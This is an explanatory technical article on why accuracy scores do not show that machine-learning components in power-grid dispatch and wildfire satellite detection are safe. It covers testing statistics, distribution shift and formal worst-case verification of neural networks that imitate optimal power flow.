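# Verifying, testing and overseeing AI in power grids and wildfire detection

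## Why a high accuracy score does not show that a system is safe

Electricity companies and fire agencies have begun to use machine learning for parts of their work. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program learns from examples instead of following rules written by an engineer. In power grids, learned models forecast demand, propose how much each power plant should produce and suggest switching moves to control-room staff. In wildfire detection, they classify satellite pixels as burning or not burning. These jobs are part of safety-critical systems, whose failure can cause death, injury, or serious damage to property or the environment. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a consensus study by an expert committee, lists power grid control among such systems, along with flight control and the emergency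 shutdown of reactors.

Developers of learned models mostly report accuracy, the share of test cases a model got right, and the National Academies say the research community tends to evaluate models on little else. A low score is a good reason to reject a model. But a grid operator or a fire chief would want to know much that can't be learned from a high score, such as which cases the model got wrong, how badly, and whether next summer will resemble the test data.

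### Checking a system and overseeing it

Verification means showing, by proof or systematic checks, that a system meets its written specification. Validation means showing that the system does what people need in the real setting; for satellite products, that involves comparing detections with independent reference data. A fire detector may meet a specification to flag every pixel above a set temperature and still be of little use to a fire service, because hot factory roofs also exceed that temperature. Testing, which means running the system on a limited number of cases and checking the results, can serve either purpose. A proof covers every case in a stated input domain (the range of conditions for which the system was trained, tested or proved), whereas a test covers only the cases that were run.

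People oversee AI systems in two main ways. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before it takes effect, as when an operator accepts a proposed switching move. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. In both arrangements the person may catch some errors, but people who work with automation also tend to go along with it, which is called automation bias.

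### How operators keep a grid within its limits

The wires of a power grid store almost no electricity, so production has to match consumption from second to second. The balance shows in the frequency of the alternating current, which is normally 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America. When consumption exceeds production, the spinning generators slow down and the frequency drops. Automatic reserves respond within seconds, and if they are too small, relays cut off blocks of customers to keep the rest of the grid running.

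Each line also has a limit on the current it can carry, because current heats the metal and a hot line sags towards the trees. Voltage at every substation has to stay within a band. If it is too high, equipment can suffer damage or disconnect itself, and if it is too low, the network may fail to deliver the power that customers draw. Electricity spreads over all the available paths, so when a relay disconnects an overloaded line, its flow shifts immediately to neighbouring lines, which may then overload too. Large blackouts often grow this way. Operators therefore follow the N-1 criterion, which requires a grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any single component. A grid can breach this rule while still supplying every customer. For example, if the loss of one transformer would overload a line, the operators have to act before anything fails.

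Optimal power flow (OPF) is the calculation that finds the cheapest output for each power plant that the grid's physics and limits allow. Power in must equal power out at every node, and lines, voltages and plants must stay inside their ranges. To include the N-1 criterion, engineers add another set of limits for each component that might fail, which makes the problem many times larger. The cheapest answer usually lies exactly on some of the limits, because cheap power tends to flow until a line reaches capacity.

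Control room operators watch measurements that arrive from substations every few seconds, and software simulates the loss of each important component every few minutes. Operators can order a power plant to raise or lower its output, switch a line in or out, adjust voltages and, as a last resort, disconnect customers.

### What a fire-detection satellite delivers

The sensor on a fire-detection satellite measures infrared radiation from patches of ground called pixels. On many established satellites, these are between a few hundred metres and a few kilometres wide. Burning vegetation radiates far more strongly than its surroundings at wavelengths near four micrometres, so a fire that fills only a small part of a pixel can still raise that pixel's reading. Software compares each pixel with its neighbours and flags those with unusually high readings.

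A fire service receives a list of flagged pixels, each with its position and time, and usually a confidence grade and an estimate of the heat given off. Thick cloud hides fires from the sensor, and a satellite in low orbit sees a place only when it passes over. The detector can miss a real fire (an omission error) or report a fire that does not exist (a commission error).

### Where the average goes wrong

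Fires are rare, which alone can make an accuracy score nearly meaningless. In an invented example, a satellite scans 10 million pixels, of which 100 contain fire. The detector catches 99% of the fires and correctly clears 99.9% of the fire-free pixels.

| | Pixels with fire | Pixels without fire |
|---|---|---|
| Detector reports fire | 99 | about 10,000 |
| Detector reports no fire | 1 | about 9,989,900 |

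Of the detector's roughly 10,100 alarms, only 99, or about 1%, are real. If a fire service sent a crew to every alarm, about 99% of the crews would find no fire, even though the detector is 99.9% accurate. A program that never reported fire would be useless, but it would be wrong only on the 100 fire pixels out of 10 million. It would therefore be 99.999% accurate and make about a hundredth as many errors as the detector.

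This result follows from the base rate b, the share of pixels that contain a fire. If s is the share of those pixels that the detector catches and f is the share of fire-free pixels that set off an alarm, then the share of alarms that are real is s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b)). Here b is 1 in 100,000 and f is 1 in 1,000, so false alarms far outnumber real ones even if the detector catches every fire. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector would have to raise no alarm on about 99.999% of fire-free pixels.

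Accuracy also counts a missed fire and a false alarm as one error each. Suppose a miss does c times as much harm as a false alarm. In the same example, the silent program's errors do 100c units of harm and the working detector's do c + 10,000, so the detector is the better choice only if c is above about 101. Somebody has to judge how much worse a missed fire is than a wasted check, because that information isn't in any test set. The imbalance is at least as clear on a grid, where an unnecessary order to turn down a cheap plant wastes money but a missed overload can start a cascade. Safety engineers include this in their concept of risk, which the National Academies define by both the frequency and the severity of harm.

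Ordinary training minimises the average error over the training examples. The National Academies point out that a learning algorithm tends to do this by giving up performance on rare cases to gain on common ones. If a grid model breaks a limit in 0.01% of ordinary hours and in half of all storm hours, and storms make up 1% of the year, its failure rate over the year is about 0.5%. The resulting accuracy of about 99.5% does not show how often the model fails in storms.

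The average also doesn't show how large the errors are. The lowest-cost OPF solution lies on some of the limits, so a model that imitates it with small errors can easily break one. Most of these violations may be trivial, but an operator needs to know the worst-case violation, which is the largest amount by which the model's output can break a limit anywhere in the input domain. Testing can find bad cases but cannot rule out worse ones, so putting a ceiling on the worst case requires a proof. The proven ceiling is called a certified bound.

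The storm example also shows that the failure rate can rise without any change to the model. If storms grow from 1% of hours to 20%, the failure rate rises from 0.5% to 10%. This is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in the training or test data and those met in use. The National Academies trace it to three causes. The training data may include few examples of some intended conditions. The data may come from simulations, which developers often need for rare and dangerous situations but which never quite match reality. Or the mix of cases may change, as with the storms.

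According to the National Academies, a drone controller that had learned by trial and error beat the Swiss champion by half a second, but human champions easily outperformed it once the track changed a little. *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* (Dietterich, 2025) explains why this can happen. Statistical guarantees for learned models hold only for inputs from the same distribution as the training data, and if real operation concentrates on inputs that the training data covers poorly, the error can be arbitrarily large. This is a practical worry for both power grids and wildfire detection, because grid conditions and fire seasons change.

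Errors may also share a cause and occur together. Two detectors that each miss 1% of fires would jointly miss only 1 in 10,000 if their misses were independent. If both miss the same fires because the same cloud covers them, they jointly miss 1 in 100, and the second detector adds nothing. On a grid, a heat wave raises demand for cooling, lowers the current that lines can safely carry and creates conditions outside a demand forecasting model's training data, all at the same time. The N-1 criterion provides a margin for the loss of one component, but several bad decisions at once can exceed that margin. Accuracy is the same whether 1,000 errors are spread over a year or occur in one evening.

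### How long a clean record has to be

A model that passes every test may still fail in use. If its true failure rate is p per trial, the chance that it passes all n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate compatible with the clean record at 95% confidence. Since ln(0.05) ≈ −3 and ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small, this rate is about 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who claimed series of operations with no deaths or complications, and described it as usable for samples larger than 30.

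The same rule gives the number of trials needed to support a claim. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. Stopping after 10,000 gives much weaker evidence than it may seem, since a model with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 would have a 37% chance of completing them without a failure. If the model fails once during the test, the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials, and the test then needs about 47,000 trials. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which applies the formula to learned object detection with LiDAR (laser ranging), treats the required number of trials as necessary but not sufficient.

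A planner who expects some failures needs even more test cases. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) considers a system whose true failure rate is about half the permitted rate. Using the paper's confidence interval, it takes roughly 77,000 randomly chosen cases to estimate the rate precisely enough to support a limit of 1 in 10,000.

All of this depends on what counts as one trial. In the LiDAR work, a trial may be a single frame or a whole recorded sequence, and the choice greatly changes the number of trials. On a grid, 30,000 snapshots taken at five-minute intervals cover only 104 days, and each snapshot closely resembles the one before. If a trial is a whole day instead, 30,000 trials take 82 years. The appropriate test length is probably somewhere in between, but it cannot be determined from the rule of three.

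Rare events reduce the effective size of the test further. Of the 10 million pixels in the hypothetical satellite example, only the 100 that contain fire can show whether the detector misses fires. Even if it detected all 100, its miss rate could still be up to 3% by the rule of three. That calculation assumes the pixels come from 100 separate fires, but they might come from only a dozen.

The bound on p holds only for the model and conditions that were tested. Thirty thousand trials without a failure in mild winters limit the failure rate only for mild winters. If a share q of future hours has conditions absent from the test, the model could fail in every one of those hours and still be consistent with the test results. The bound on its future failure rate is therefore about 3/n + q, where n is the number of trials. If q is 1%, the bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100, and more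 testing in mild winters cannot bring it below 1 in 100. Retraining the model also changes p, so the old trials do not automatically apply to the retrained model.

Even when conditions stay the same, a tester can invalidate a statistical bound on failures by checking results as they come in and stopping when they look good, because the usual guarantee assumes that the number of trials was fixed beforehand. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) constructs a bound that stays valid however often the tester checks. It puts an upper limit on the probability that the next case will produce a kind of failure not yet seen, which is useful where developers repair or plan for each known kind. The basic method needs test inputs drawn from the conditions of use. An extension handles a known difference between test and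 use, but not unforeseen changes.

### Joining machine learning to safety engineering

The National Academies' committee asked how machine-learning components could fit into established safety engineering in systems such as automated vehicles, medical robots and the power grid. Its report describes what was known at the end of 2024. The committee's central finding is that machine-learning researchers and safety engineers have different methods, standards and cultures, and interact very little.

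A safety engineer lists what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be, adds safeguards until the remaining risk is tolerable, and then verifies and validates the result against written requirements. A learned component fits badly into this process. According to the National Academies, its specification is a set of training examples, and it is always incomplete because nobody can collect an example for every combination of inputs. Safety then depends on the model behaving smoothly between the examples. Dietterich proposes checking this by bounding how far a network's output strays from a straight line drawn between neighbouring training examples, but warns that existing methods for doing so may not scale.

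A National Academies committee compares 97.0% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with an error rate of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, a common baseline for safety-critical systems. It concludes that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot close the gap. The comparison is rough. The 97.0% figure, from a 2019 paper, measures accuracy per image. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) explains that engineers set reliability targets per hour for equipment that runs continuously and per use for equipment that acts only occasionally. One misread image need not cause an accident, because another subsystem may catch the error or the system may read the next image correctly. If errors on successive images were independent, a 3% error rate would make the chance of six wrong images in a row less than one in a billion. But the errors are not independent,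 because a network that misclassifies an object in one image will usually misclassify it in the next. The committee's conclusion therefore stands, but it depends as much on errors having shared causes as on the 97.0% figure.

Testing alone could hardly show that a system meets such a target. By the rule of three, demonstrating a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. The National Academies emphasize the design of the whole system: fault detection, backup sensors of a different kind that work in conditions where a camera fails, and components that estimate their own uncertainty in each case. The system can then act more cautiously when uncertainty is high.

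For the learned component, the National Academies favour dividing the intended conditions into a catalogue of scenarios and setting an error target for each according to the potential harm. A separate team would then collect its own data and test the component on each scenario. This would have exposed the problem with storm hours in the invented grid model above. Each component would also have a detector for unfamiliar inputs. The committee calls the approach promising but acknowledges that the detector's measured performance is a reliable guide only if the unfamiliar inputs used to test it are representative of future ones, which nobody can check before the system goes into use.

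The committee also finds that formal proof methods do not scale to the large networks used in computer vision, so verification there has to rely on testing. This finding applies less to grid calculations, where a much smaller network is often enough.

### What an accuracy test does establish

Accuracy estimates a model's average performance in the conditions of use if the test cases are a fair, independent sample of those conditions, their labels are right and the developers kept them out of training. For a model that scores 97% on 10,000 such cases, the margin of error is about a third of a percentage point either way, which is small enough to compare two models or to notice that a new version has become worse.

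A measured error rate can also support a safety argument if it measures the kind of error that affects safety. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) derives the largest tolerable failure probability of a learned classifier from the safety objectives of the system around it, and turns this into a limit on misses. In its worked example, the classifier may miss at most 10% of what it should detect in testing. That rate would be alarming for a component on its own, but it can be acceptable if the rest of the system compensates for the misses, and the safety argument has to show that it does.

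Tests can show that a system is unsafe more easily than they can show that it is safe. Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 or more trials without a failure, but showing that the rate is far above that may take very few. If a grid model breaks a limit in three of its first hundred storm hours, the remaining trials are unnecessary because the test has already shown that the failure rate is too high.

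## Proving limits on a neural network that dispatches power plants

Grid researchers have mostly proved limits on neural networks that imitate optimal power flow (OPF). A neural network consists of layers of simple arithmetic units whose settings come from training examples. The OPF networks take the demand at every point on the grid and return how much power each plant should produce. They are small by the standards of modern AI, often with only a few hundred units, so a computer can work out the worst answer they could give across a stated range of demand.

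Neural networks are trained to imitate OPF because they are faster. Wind and solar output is uncertain, so an operator may want answers for thousands of possible versions of the next few hours, and a conventional solver has to solve each one from scratch. A trained network needs only a few matrix multiplications per answer. The gain is greatest on problems that also involve switching lines. *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching* (Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues, 2025) studies which lines to switch off so that they cannot start wildfires. An exact solver takes more than 15 hours for a test grid of 118 buses (the points where lines, plants and customers connect), and an operator has less than a day to decide.

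The simplest form of the problem is DC-OPF. Despite its name it describes an alternating-current grid, but it treats every voltage as constant and keeps only the voltage angles, which measure how far the voltage wave at one bus runs ahead of the wave at another. Power flows from the leading bus to the lagging one, in proportion to the difference. With gᵢ for the plant output at bus i, dᵢ for the demand, θᵢ for the angle and bᵢⱼ for a constant of the line between buses i and j, the problem is to minimise the total cost Σ cᵢgᵢ subject to these conditions:

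- At every bus, gᵢ − dᵢ = Σⱼ bᵢⱼ(θᵢ − θⱼ), so that whatever the bus does not consume leaves through its lines.
- On every line, |bᵢⱼ(θᵢ − θⱼ)| ≤ Fᵢⱼ, where Fᵢⱼ is the most the line may carry.
- At every plant, gᵢ stays between a minimum and a maximum.

The network predicts the output of all plants except one. The remaining plant, at the slack bus, makes up the difference between total demand and the predicted total. Production therefore always matches consumption in the model, but the slack plant may have to exceed its limits, and any power line may overload.

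### Searching every possible demand at once

Most of these networks use a unit called a ReLU, which leaves a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Suppose a grid has a single load d, anywhere between 0.6 and 1.0, and a network sets a plant's output to d + 2·ReLU(d − 0.95). The plant's limit is 1.03. The network passes tests at loads of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, where its output equals the load. At a load of 1.0, its output is 1.10, which is 0.07 over the limit.

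The violations begin at about d = 0.977 and take up less than 6% of the range, so 50 randomly chosen tests would miss all of them about one time in twenty. With one load, the engineer can test more densely. But the 118-bus test grid has 99 loads, and if each can vary between a minimum and a maximum, the input domain is a box with about 6 × 10²⁹ corners.

The solution is to give each ReLU its own variable b, which can only be 0 or 1. In the example, let z = d − 0.95, which lies between −0.35 and 0.05, and let y be the unit's output. Four inequalities then reproduce the unit exactly: y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ 0.05·b and y ≤ z + 0.35·(1 − b). If b is 0, the first and third force y to be 0, and the second then requires z to be at most 0. If b is 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z, and the first then requires z to be at least 0.

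Once b is fixed, the rest of the problem is linear and the largest output is easy to find. When b = 0, the load and the output are both at most 0.95. When b = 1, the output is 3d − 1.9, which peaks at 1.10. The larger value, 1.10, is the exact worst case over the whole domain, and the calculation also identifies the load that causes it.

A real network has many such units, and 150 of them allow 2¹⁵⁰ combinations of yes and no. A mixed-integer program is an optimisation problem with some variables restricted to whole numbers, and its solvers avoid trying every combination. They let some of the yes/no variables take values in between, which puts an upper limit on the violation for a whole group of combinations at once. They discard the group if that limit is no higher than the worst violation found so far. If the solver finishes, it gives the exact size of the worst violation. If it runs out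 of time, it still gives the worst violation it found and an upper limit on the size of any violation.

### The first worst-case results for OPF networks

Venzke, Qu and colleagues introduced this method in *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (2020) for networks that predict DC-OPF solutions. They used seven test grids with 9 to 300 buses and let each load vary separately between 60% and 100% of its maximum. For each grid they solved DC-OPF for 100,000 demand patterns, kept 80% for training and 20% for testing, and trained five networks with three layers of 50 units. On the test patterns, the average error in plant output was below 1% of the plants' range on every grid.

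The table gives violations in megawatts (MW) for three of the grids, averaged over the five networks. The middle column covers all training and test patterns.

| Grid and type of limit | Average on test set | Worst in all the data | Proved worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses, lines | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 57 buses, plants | 0.24 | 4.2 | 23.7 |
| 118 buses, lines | 1.35 | 15.6 | 510.8 |
| 118 buses, plants | 8.21 | 149.4 | 997.8 |
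| 300 buses, lines | 96.13 | 692.7 | 3,449.3 |
| 300 buses, plants | 15.33 | 474.5 | 3,658.5 |

On the 118-bus grid, the average line violation is 1.35 MW, which is tiny compared with the maximum demand of 4,242 MW. The worst violation in 100,000 sampled demand patterns is 15.6 MW, which is also fairly harmless. The proved worst case is nearly 33 times larger than the worst sampled one. The solver ran until the gap between the worst violation it had found and the upper limit had closed, so at least one permitted demand pattern makes the neural network overload a line by the proved amount.

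The slack plant accounts for much of this because it has to absorb the sum of all the other plants' errors. Those errors mostly cancel on an ordinary pattern, but in a corner of the box they can all have the same sign and add up. Across the 35 networks, the worst plant violation was at the slack plant 18 times, and the worst line violation was on a line connected to the slack bus 24 times.

For the 57-bus grid, the same method proved that no demand in the domain can make the networks overload any line. However, the same networks can still push a plant 23.7 MW past its limit.

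The word "exact" is slightly too strong because Venzke and colleagues took a shortcut to keep the search small. They fixed the state of every neural network unit that was always on, or always off, throughout the training and test data, which removed more than half of the yes/no variables. If an untested demand pattern would switch one of those units, the search misrepresents the network for that pattern. A strict proof would need a separate check that the fixed units never switch anywhere in the domain.

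The worst cases were at the edges of the domain, where a network has training examples on one side only. Venzke and colleagues therefore certified the networks on a narrower range of loads than the range used for training. On the 39-, 57- and 118-bus grids, narrowing each load's range from 60–100% to 68–92% cut every worst-case figure to below a fifth of its original value. An engineer can apply this by training a network on a wider range of loads than the grid will need. But the narrower certificate applies only while every load is within its range. If 99 loads varied independently, as in the samples, they would practically never all be within range at once. Real loads rise and fall together, which makes this more likely, but one factory closing for the day could take the grid outside the certified domain.

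### Faster bounds, at the price of slack

The exact search took about five minutes per network on a laptop, averaged over the seven grids. Venzke and colleagues also searched for the furthest the network's answer could stray from the true optimum. That search includes the OPF problem itself, and the solver did not finish within three hours for the two largest grids. Every unit in the neural network adds another yes/no variable, so researchers have turned to methods that calculate an upper limit on the worst case without finding it exactly.

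In a second small example, the network's output is ReLU(d − 0.8) − ReLU(d − 0.9), with d again between 0.6 and 1.0. The first term lies between 0 and 0.2 and the second between 0 and 0.1. Interval arithmetic, the crudest method, subtracts the smallest second term from the largest first term, which gives a ceiling of 0.2. This ceiling is sound, because the output never exceeds it, but it is twice the true maximum of 0.1. The first term is 0.2 only when d is 1.0, and the second is 0 only when d is 0.9 or less, so the output can't reach 0.2.

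CROWN, a family of bounding methods, does better by keeping track of d. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. For a unit whose input z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, *Neural Network Certification Informed Power System Transient Stability Preventive Control* (2024) gives the upper line as u(z − l)/(u − l) and the lower line as αz, where α may be any number from 0 to 1. In the example, the upper line for the first ReLU is (d − 0.6)/2 and the lower line for the second is α(d − 0.9), so the output never exceeds (d − 0.6)/2 − α(d − 0.9). With α = 0 the ceiling is still 0.2, but with α = ½ the d terms cancel and the ceiling drops to 0.15, the lowest possible for any α. The step that searches for good values of α is called α-CROWN.

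The verifier closes the remaining gap by splitting the range of d at 0.9. For d up to 0.9, the second ReLU is exactly zero and the first reaches at most 0.1. For d above 0.9, both units are on and the output is exactly 0.1. The upper bound across both ranges is therefore 0.1, the true maximum. If the limit had been 0.12, interval arithmetic and the straight-line bounds would both have returned "unknown", but this single split would have proved that the output stays within the limit. In larger networks, β-CROWN splits on whether individual units are on or off, and branch and bound repeats this until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time.

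Software called α,β-CROWN combines these steps. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a general engine for bounding nonlinear functions, which matters for power grids because their equations contain nonlinearities other than ReLUs. It also won the field's annual competition in 2026, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The field considers a wrong answer much worse than no answer, and the scoring reflects this by giving a tool 10 points for a correct answer and none for "unknown", and deducting 150 for a wrong one.

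### Alternating-current grids with up to 793 buses

DC-OPF leaves out voltage limits, and a real control room cannot. The full problem, AC-OPF, describes the voltage at each bus n by two numbers, a real part vʳ and an imaginary part vⁱ. The currents follow from the voltages through a fixed matrix Y that holds the grid's wiring: i = Yv. The active power that a bus feeds into the grid is p = vʳiʳ + vⁱiⁱ. The reactive power, which sloshes back and forth without doing net work but strongly affects voltage, is q = vⁱiʳ − vʳiⁱ. AC-OPF minimises the same cost as before, subject to these conditions:

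- At every bus, p and q equal the plant's active and reactive output minus the demand.
- The active and reactive output of every plant stays within its range.
- The voltage magnitude √((vʳ)² + (vⁱ)²) at every bus stays within its band.
- The current on every line stays below its limit.

The currents depend on the voltages, so p and q contain products of unknowns, and the yes/no method no longer gives a linear problem. Exact solvers soon become impractical.

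In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) therefore used CROWN on test grids with 57, 118, 300 and 793 buses, at loads between 60% and 100% of nominal. They compared two designs. A "power network" predicts only each plant's active output and voltage, and a conventional program then calculates the state of the rest of the grid. A "voltage network" predicts the voltage at every bus, from which the formulas above give everything else. The power networks were 40 to 140 times as fast as the conventional AC-OPF solver in PyPower, an open-source package, and the voltage networks were 6,780 to 60,397 times as fast. These ratios would probably be smaller against a fast commercial solver. All the networks scored at least 95.8% on the paper's measure of cost optimality.

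The designs also differ in how much can be verified. A program completes the power network's answer by repeated approximation, so CROWN has no fixed chain of formulas to follow. Giraud and colleagues could therefore bound only the plants' own outputs and voltages for that design, whereas they could bound every limit on the grid for the voltage network.

Giraud and colleagues' main idea was to use the bounds during training as well as afterwards. Ordinary training penalises violations on the training examples. Verification-informed training also uses CROWN to calculate an upper bound on the violation of each limit over the entire input domain, and adds the average of these bounds to the training loss. CROWN cannot handle the products in the power equations directly, so they enclosed each product between flat surfaces, which fit more tightly when the ranges of its two factors are narrower.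 For this reason they first spent 50 rounds on ordinary training, then added the penalties for voltages and currents, and added the penalties for plant output only after round 300, when the earlier penalties had narrowed the ranges. On the 793-bus grid this lengthened training from about 20 hours to 28.

After training, the researchers applied the full α,β-CROWN to the original equations. The software can only check whether a violation always stays below a given threshold, so they used binary search to find a low threshold that it could prove. If it proved a threshold, that became the new upper bound. If it found a counterexample or ran out of time, they kept the existing bound and tried a higher threshold. The true violation never exceeds the final bound, but time limits of 100 or 300 seconds can leave that bound higher than necessary.

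The largest violations for the voltage network on the 793-bus grid are given below in "per unit", which expresses a value relative to a reference. For voltage, 1.0 per unit is the nominal level.

| Quantity | Ordinary training: worst in 5,000 tests | Ordinary training: certified bound | Verification-informed: worst in 5,000 tests | Verification-informed: certified bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage | 0.01 | 53.0 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
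| Active plant output | 0.75 | 3,820 | 0.76 | 4.66 |
| Reactive plant output | 0.39 | 3,559 | 0.54 | 6.72 |

### What a bound of 0.35 per unit means

Giraud and colleagues describe this as the first complete verification of all operational constraints for large AC-OPF networks. This means that the verifier produced an upper bound for every type of violation. Nearly all of the bounds are above zero, so those violations have not been ruled out. Among the voltage networks, only the line limits on the 57-bus grid were proved free of violations.

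Grid voltages normally have to stay within about 5% to 10% of nominal. The certificate allows violations of up to 0.35 per unit beyond those limits, so voltages could reach around 1.4 times nominal or fall to about 0.6. Protective equipment would disconnect customers and plants well before either point. Giraud and colleagues write that the bound "might still need to be further reduced" before widespread use, but a useful bound on voltage violations would have to be at or very near zero.

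The new training clearly improved how much anyone can prove about the network, but that doesn't mean it made the network 150 times safer. The ordinary network's true worst voltage violation lies somewhere between 0.01, which the tests found, and the proven upper bound of 53.0. No grid could reach 53 times its nominal voltage, and the bound is that high mostly because bounds become loose on a network trained without regard to them. For the verification-informed network, the true worst case lies between 0.05 and 0.35. The two ranges overlap, and on the test set the verification-informed network's worst violation was the larger one. The tighter bound is still a real gain, because nobody can put a network into service based on an upper bound of 53.

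The training penalty averages over the grid's components, so individual components can still have large violations. On the 118-bus grid, more than 70% of the plant limits had certified violations below 0.5% of the plant's capacity, but one plant had a certified violation of 10.83%. Narrowing the input domain, which had worked well for DC-OPF, helped the power networks but not the voltage networks. The voltage bounds stayed large even on very small domains because of the products in the power equations.

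The bounded voltages are also the network's own predictions, and the demand they imply at each bus under the grid equations may differ from the demand the network was given. For the whole 793-bus grid, the two agreed to within 1.3% for active power. Bus by bus, the average agreement after verification-informed training was only 84.9% for active power and 72.0% for reactive power, both worse than after ordinary training. If operators sent the resulting orders to the plants, the grid would therefore settle into a somewhat different state from the certified one. The power network avoids this problem because a conventional program calculates the state that follows from its orders, but the verifier cannot analyze that calculation. Giraud and colleagues plan to look for certified bounds on its result, which would remove this trade-off.

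### Clamping and repairing the output

Giraud and colleagues point out that operators control plant output directly, so if the network sets a plant's output above its maximum, software can lower it to that maximum. They are therefore less concerned about the bound of 4.66 on active output than about voltages and line flows, which nobody can set directly.

Clamping keeps each output within its limits but doesn't ensure that the outputs together balance power. Power cut from one plant's order has to come from somewhere else, and 4.66 units are 466 MW if a unit stands for 100 MW, as is customary. Khandelwal, Basistha and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Width for Alternating Current Optimal Power Flow Proxies*, measured the effect of clamping on a 118-bus network. It eliminated the limit violations and raised the extra cost relative to the optimum only from 0.05% to 0.07%. But the average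 error in the power balance fell only from 0.0485 to 0.0399 per unit, so most of it remained.

A more thorough approach is to add a final stage that repairs the network's answer. In *Optimization Learning*, Van Hentenryck (2025) advocates networks with repair or completion layers that produce feasible solutions by design, with guarantees on their quality. The proof then has to cover the repair step, which engineers write themselves and can check by ordinary means, rather than the trained network. The repair step resembles a run-time check, and it has to be fast, or it uses up the time the network saved.

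Khandelwal and colleagues also use a training method that produces smaller networks, which they argue are much easier to certify because the effort of branch and bound grows steeply with the number of units. The method starts with a very small network and adds units only while accuracy still improves. For the 118-bus grid, it stopped at two layers of 50 units, whereas earlier work had used up to four layers of 1,024. The resulting network had a lower cost error than a comparison network with layers of 472 units. Their argument is plausible, but they did not run a verifier on these networks.

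### Grids that change while the network is in use

The proofs by Venzke et al. and Giraud et al. assume that the grid's wiring stays the same. When a line trips, the matrix that links voltages to flows changes, and a certificate for line flows on the intact grid no longer applies. The operator loses the guarantee just when the N-1 criterion matters most. For DC-OPF, an engineer could in principle repeat the proof for each single-line outage. The 118-bus grid has 186 lines, so at about five minutes per proof this would take a laptop around 15 hours. There are also 17,205 pairs of lines that could fail together, and a neural network trained on the intact grid would probably show large violations in many of these cases.

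Several papers from 2026 address this gap, but none closes it. *Loop-OPF* (2026) describes a learned method that must find a single set of plant outputs that is safe both on an intact 300-bus grid and after each of 32 line outages. It met all the limits in every one of 2,000 test cases, while two earlier designs without a repair step did so in only 1.4% and 15.7% of them. By the rule of three, the result is still compatible with a failure in about 1 of every 670 cases. The outages also cover only the 32 lines with the heaviest flows, excluding any whose loss would cut off part of the grid.

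Rahman, Qin and Kekatos (2026) prove something narrower in *AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network*. Their network predicts the grid's voltages for given plant outputs, rather than choosing the outputs, and is trained only on the intact grid. To predict what happens after a line fails, they use the fact that losing a line has the same effect as a suitable change in the power entering the grid at its two ends. The size of that change depends on the voltages, so they guess the voltages, calculate the change, run the network, and repeat with the new voltages. They derive conditions under which these repetitions must settle on one answer, and certify that the conditions hold for every single-line outage they tested on the 118-bus grid. That answer may still differ from the grid's true state, because the network has errors of its own, and the proof doesn't establish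 that the true state respects the grid's limits.

Other results suggest that networks built for changing grids have more basic problems. An engineer can describe the same grid in many equivalent ways, for instance by listing the buses in a different order, and the right answer stays the same. *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence* (2026) checks two trained networks against thirteen such equivalences and finds that their answers depend on how the input describes the grid. On each of the thirteen, the trained networks passed or failed exactly as untrained copies with random settings did. Adding equivalent descriptions to the training data had mixed effects, and none of the retrained networks produced an answer that satisfied the AC equations. The sample is small because the study could obtain only two networks in working order. *PowerModels-ACOPF-AI*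 (2026), which presents another new AC-OPF model, lists the lack of feasibility guarantees and of outage constraints among the model's limitations.

When the neural network itself switches lines, as in the wildfire problem, its decisions change the grid. Chevalier and colleagues studied how much demand such a network could leave without power if operators then adjusted the plants as well as possible. They let demand vary by up to 25% either way and used optimisation to search for the worst case. The cases they found cut off 1.2 to 1.4 times as much demand as the worst of 100 random samples on the 118-bus grid, and 2.6 to 3.6 times as much on a 24-bus grid. The largest networks had almost 10 million parameters, and the search took about half a minute. The search proves that the worst case is at least as bad as the one it finds, which can be enough to reject a network. Approving one would require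 an upper limit on the worst case, which Chevalier and colleagues leave to future work.

### Time, faulty data and rounding

OPF models a grid in steady state, and the certificates cover only that state. A neural network's dispatches for 12:00 and 12:05 may each be within limits, but moving from one to the other may require a coal plant to change its output faster than it physically can. Giraud and colleagues list such ramping limits as future work. The certificates also don't cover the seconds after a fault, when generators can swing out of step with each other even if the grid is within limits before the fault and in the planned state after it.

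Researchers study that problem separately. The 2024 paper on transient stability mentioned above uses CROWN-type bounds to choose preventive actions against it. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) trains a network to assess stability across many grid layouts, but checks the network on medium-sized layouts by sampling, because the computation needed for formal verification grows too steeply with system size. Nobody has yet combined a stability proof with a dispatch proof for the same large grid.

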